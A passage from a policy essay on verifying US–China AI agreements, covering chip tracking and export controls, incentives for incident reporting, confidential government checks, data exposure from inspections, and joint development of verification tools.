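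*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, describes what the US and Chinese governments lack. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has wide powers over companies, but it divides those powers among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, which suggests that Beijing is at least considering domestic restraints.

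As of early December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend and that they will meet there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit's main topics are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington wants to narrow the discussions to economic priorities. AI safety could still come up when the two presidents meet, but neither government appears to have announced a verification proposal.

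## Where the purposes get in each other's way

The US government is trying to keep powerful AI chips out of China while asking China to cooperate on AI safety. The same tools could serve both aims, because a chip that can prove its location would help to catch smugglers and to check compliance with a treaty. But using a tool for one purpose may make it less useful for another.

### Chip tracking and Chinese suspicion

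On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed US experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied this, and within a week it published a blog post in English and Chinese saying its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025).

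Chinese state media then attacked the Chip Security Act itself. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) accused American politicians of turning commercial hardware into a tool for surveillance and control, and said the act could let someone disable a chip without its user's consent. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) warned that attackers could exploit the trackers.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence it quotes from the bill says only that nobody may read the act as requiring them. At least on that wording, Zeng was wrong to suggest that the act is a plan for remote shutdowns. A Chinese buyer still has no guarantee that a later law won't require kill switches.

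Nvidia's tracking software gives such a buyer some reason to worry about later changes. In late 2025 the company described it as an optional program to help customers monitor the health and inventory of their chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A year later Nvidia announced a requirement for some foreign cloud companies, partly to supply evidence for US Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software still only reports on chips and doesn't disable them, but its purpose changed within a year, and Chinese customers had no say.

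In November 2026 Chinese officials complained mainly about losing access to chips, not about tracking. A foreign ministry spokesman, asked on 11 November about American bills that included the Chip Security Act, said only that China's position was consistent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ泡沫】黃仁勳事件下美官員促收緊對華先進AI芯片限制* (2026). Six days later he called the new US rule on remote access "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested the dispute might affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety.

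The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, one day before the rule came out and four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The partners belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to strengthen technology supply chains. In the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they reaffirm that they will cooperate to enforce their policies against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technologies. They also plan five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on the security of AI systems. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groups in AI.

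If these countries shared chip-tracking data, Chinese officials could easily see tracking as the work of a rival bloc. But the bloc is loose. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes the declaration as non-binding and notes that Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with China within days of signing it. Singapore signed too, and the next day the US rule put it among the countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

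Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test verification methods that could later support international agreements, while making the controls work better. They are probably right about the technical side. By chasing smugglers for years, officials would learn how often location checks fail and which dummies fool inspectors. But they wouldn't learn whether China would accept the same tools. Under export controls, American officials check chips that other countries have bought and nobody checks the chips in America, whereas a treaty would have to apply to both sides.

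No Chinese official appears to have rejected treaty verification because of export tracking, so the damage is reasonable to fear but not established. The two governments also kept talking after the new chip rule. Three days later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

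Experience with procedures, such as choosing serial numbers at random and testing whether a server runs, could transfer most easily from export enforcement to a treaty. China could use these procedures on American chips without trusting any American device. A treaty would probably need a separate design for anything built into hardware, and both sides would need to have examined it.

### Candid reports and the fear of punishment

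Early warning depends on people admitting that something went wrong, and the threat of punishment discourages them. Suppose a developer considers only what a report would cost it. It will report an incident when

cost of reporting < chance that the authorities find out anyway × cost of being caught hiding it

If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being caught hiding an incident, and being caught would cost it $1 million, it will report the incident only if doing so costs less than $100,000. Losing a frightened customer could easily cost it more than that. Raising the penalty for the incident itself makes the developer less likely to report if it would also have to pay that penalty after an honest report.

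Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days, provided the violation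 was inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years. It can still record the violation.

AI laws mostly protect employees who report on their company, rather than companies that report their own incidents. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and warn the authorities of a serious danger. It also requires large developers to give those staff a way to report anonymously within the company. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Neither law appears to promise a developer a lower penalty for promptly reporting its own incident. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so an honest incident report could be used as evidence against the developer that filed it.

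The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a chip-smuggling bill that has passed the US Senate, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also protect informants from dismissal and require officials to investigate credible reports within 60 days. This should help expose smugglers, but it could also make an honest company more nervous about discussing a suspicious order internally, since any employee present would have a financial reason to report it first.

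BIS, the US export-control agency, already encourages exporters to report their own violations. Its penalty guidelines, as revised in 2024, treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty and deliberate silence about a significant violation as a reason for a higher one. These provisions affect both sides of the inequality above.

If developers are protected when they report incidents, a careless one could admit each break-in and change nothing. The aviation rules limit this by setting a deadline for reports and excluding repeat offenders. OpenAI would not have qualified for such protection after the Medicare breach, because it had known about the breach for at least 29 days when it told the Australian government. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of unintended incidents while still letting victims claim compensation and regulators order repairs.

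Such a rule would work less well for developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can publish a lesson without revealing who made the mistake. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had the incident, even if it wasn't named.

### Checks that only governments can see

A confidential check can settle a dispute between two governments without giving the public any way to judge the result. The SALT agreements of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles, led to a joint commission in which each side could question the other's compliance. Its rules kept the discussions private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

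The privacy let each government explain itself or give way without appearing to surrender in public. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that looked like illegal missile launchers. The Soviet Union said they were for launch control, and American officials accepted this after seeing more evidence. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

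But people outside the two governments could not tell whether the explanations were good or whether officials had overlooked violations to protect the agreement. American critics suspected the latter. The State Department published an account of the disputes in 1978, when many of the suspicions were already years old.

Confidential verification of AI could have the same effect. Two governments might use an enclave to confirm that a model passed a secret test, without anyone else learning what the test was. Governments also have reasons to welcome a good result, because they buy AI systems, want their national companies to succeed, and may want to preserve a treaty they negotiated. A citizen who distrusts both the company and the government learns little from hearing that the company has satisfied the government.

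California's SB 53 is a partial remedy. It exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information. There are so few large developers that officials may have to make the summary vague to keep it anonymous.

Publishing more about the check itself would help without exposing the evidence. A verifier could say what it tested, how much access it had, how large a violation it could have missed, and whether its conclusion depends on secret material. METR did something similar when it listed the evidence it could and could not discuss after its work at Anthropic. For checks between governments, a legislative committee that includes the opposition could read the secret part. The public would still have to trust the committee, but some of its members would gain politically from exposing a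 bad check.

Some officials would object that even this much detail could help a cheater learn which violations the verifier is likely to miss. That is a good reason to delay publishing some weaknesses until the verifier has fixed them, but not to withhold the overall result.

### Data that could guide a thief or saboteur

In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, inside the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. It found them through an Nvidia program that data-centre operators use to monitor their servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, people outside the data centre can often reach this program, sometimes without a password. Nvidia did not deny the finding but called smuggling insignificant.

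For export control enforcers, this was an easy success. It was also a security failure, because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use the same opening to learn which networks contain valuable chips. Lava could not identify which building the chips were in. A register that also listed the buildings' addresses would be much more useful to both verifiers and saboteurs.

Inspectors who visit a site learn still more. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors could gather detailed information about the installed hardware and its weaknesses. An inspector who came only to count chips might also notice what security system protects them.

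Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of limiting what a rival learns. Its members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

Those limits did not prevent accusations of misuse. When the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure in America and Europe. Supporters of the treaty replied that commercial satellites already took comparable pictures. Russia left the following year. The same argument could arise over large commercial data centres. Their addresses are often public, but the layout of their power supply, cooling and security is not.

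A verifier can often do its work with less data. A location check could report that a chip is in Malaysia without identifying the building. An operator could also keep its detailed register and give the verifier a cryptographic commitment to it, which would stop the operator from changing it later unnoticed. The verifier would then ask to see a random sample. A sample of 300 chips is usually enough to detect a 1 per cent loss, and would reveal only 0.03 per cent of a register of a million. But 300 randomly chosen chips would probably include some from every large site, so sampling protects details of the equipment better than addresses.

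### Keeping data to one purpose

NASA's role in aviation incident reporting suggests that a separate organisation should collect data that people are afraid to share. A treaty inspectorate could hold chip records but be barred from passing them to any country's export-control agency. BIS would keep its own records for smuggling cases. Incident reports could go to a safety body that does not impose fines, with exceptions written in advance for serious harm and deliberate concealment.

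This separation might let a known smuggler stay in business. Suppose treaty inspectors in China find chips that someone smuggled from Singapore. Under a strict rule, they could not tell BIS, and American politicians would find that hard to defend. But if the inspectors did tell BIS, China would have a strong reason to keep them away from any building that might contain smuggled chips, including the buildings where a treaty violation would be easiest to hide. A compromise might require chips to be declared without any questions about their origin, perhaps for a limited period, so that inspectors could count them all.

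A written rule may not reassure a rival, because a government can change it or break it in secret. A device that never collects the extra data offers stronger protection. For example, a meter that cannot record location can't reveal it, even if the law changes. But the rival has to be able to confirm that the meter works as claimed, so it needs to help design and test the meter.

### Developing the tools together

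Bucknall and colleagues examine whether rivals can do such work safely. They consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety research: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks and conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are less risky than shared infrastructure or joint model evaluations.

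Their main reason is that verification usually confirms a claim someone has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used doesn't help anyone build a better model, but an evaluation can, because a technique that draws out a model's highest score on a dangerous task may also make the model more useful for that task.

Mathematical methods for proving what a system does can reveal properties its developers did not know about. Designing a monitor inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, which neither side wants to share. Bucknall and colleagues think devices that work independently of the chip's design could avoid some of this sharing.

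They also warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed tool and later use it to fake compliance. They propose developing the tool in the open and paying substantial rewards to people who find faults. This is persuasive for software, which anyone can read and test, but less so for hardware, because a published design doesn't show that the finished chip matches it. Open development also shows a cheater how the tool works, so it suits tools that stay secure when everyone knows the design, as good encryption does.

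Two Cold War examples give some support for joint work. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped arms-control talks progress. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

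Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation, and their ratings are informed judgements, not experimental results. Shih and colleagues reach a compatible view, but two people worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. American and Chinese academics already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, but their governments cooperate much less. A verification tool for a treaty would need government approval.

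Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommends parallel safety work, which would avoid most of the risks of a shared laboratory. But if each country develops its verification tools alone, each will later have to persuade the other that its devices contain no backdoor. Nvidia was already struggling to do this in 2025. A sensible first joint project would be small and easy to examine, such as an open-source program for comparing chip records or a power meter that either side could take apart.
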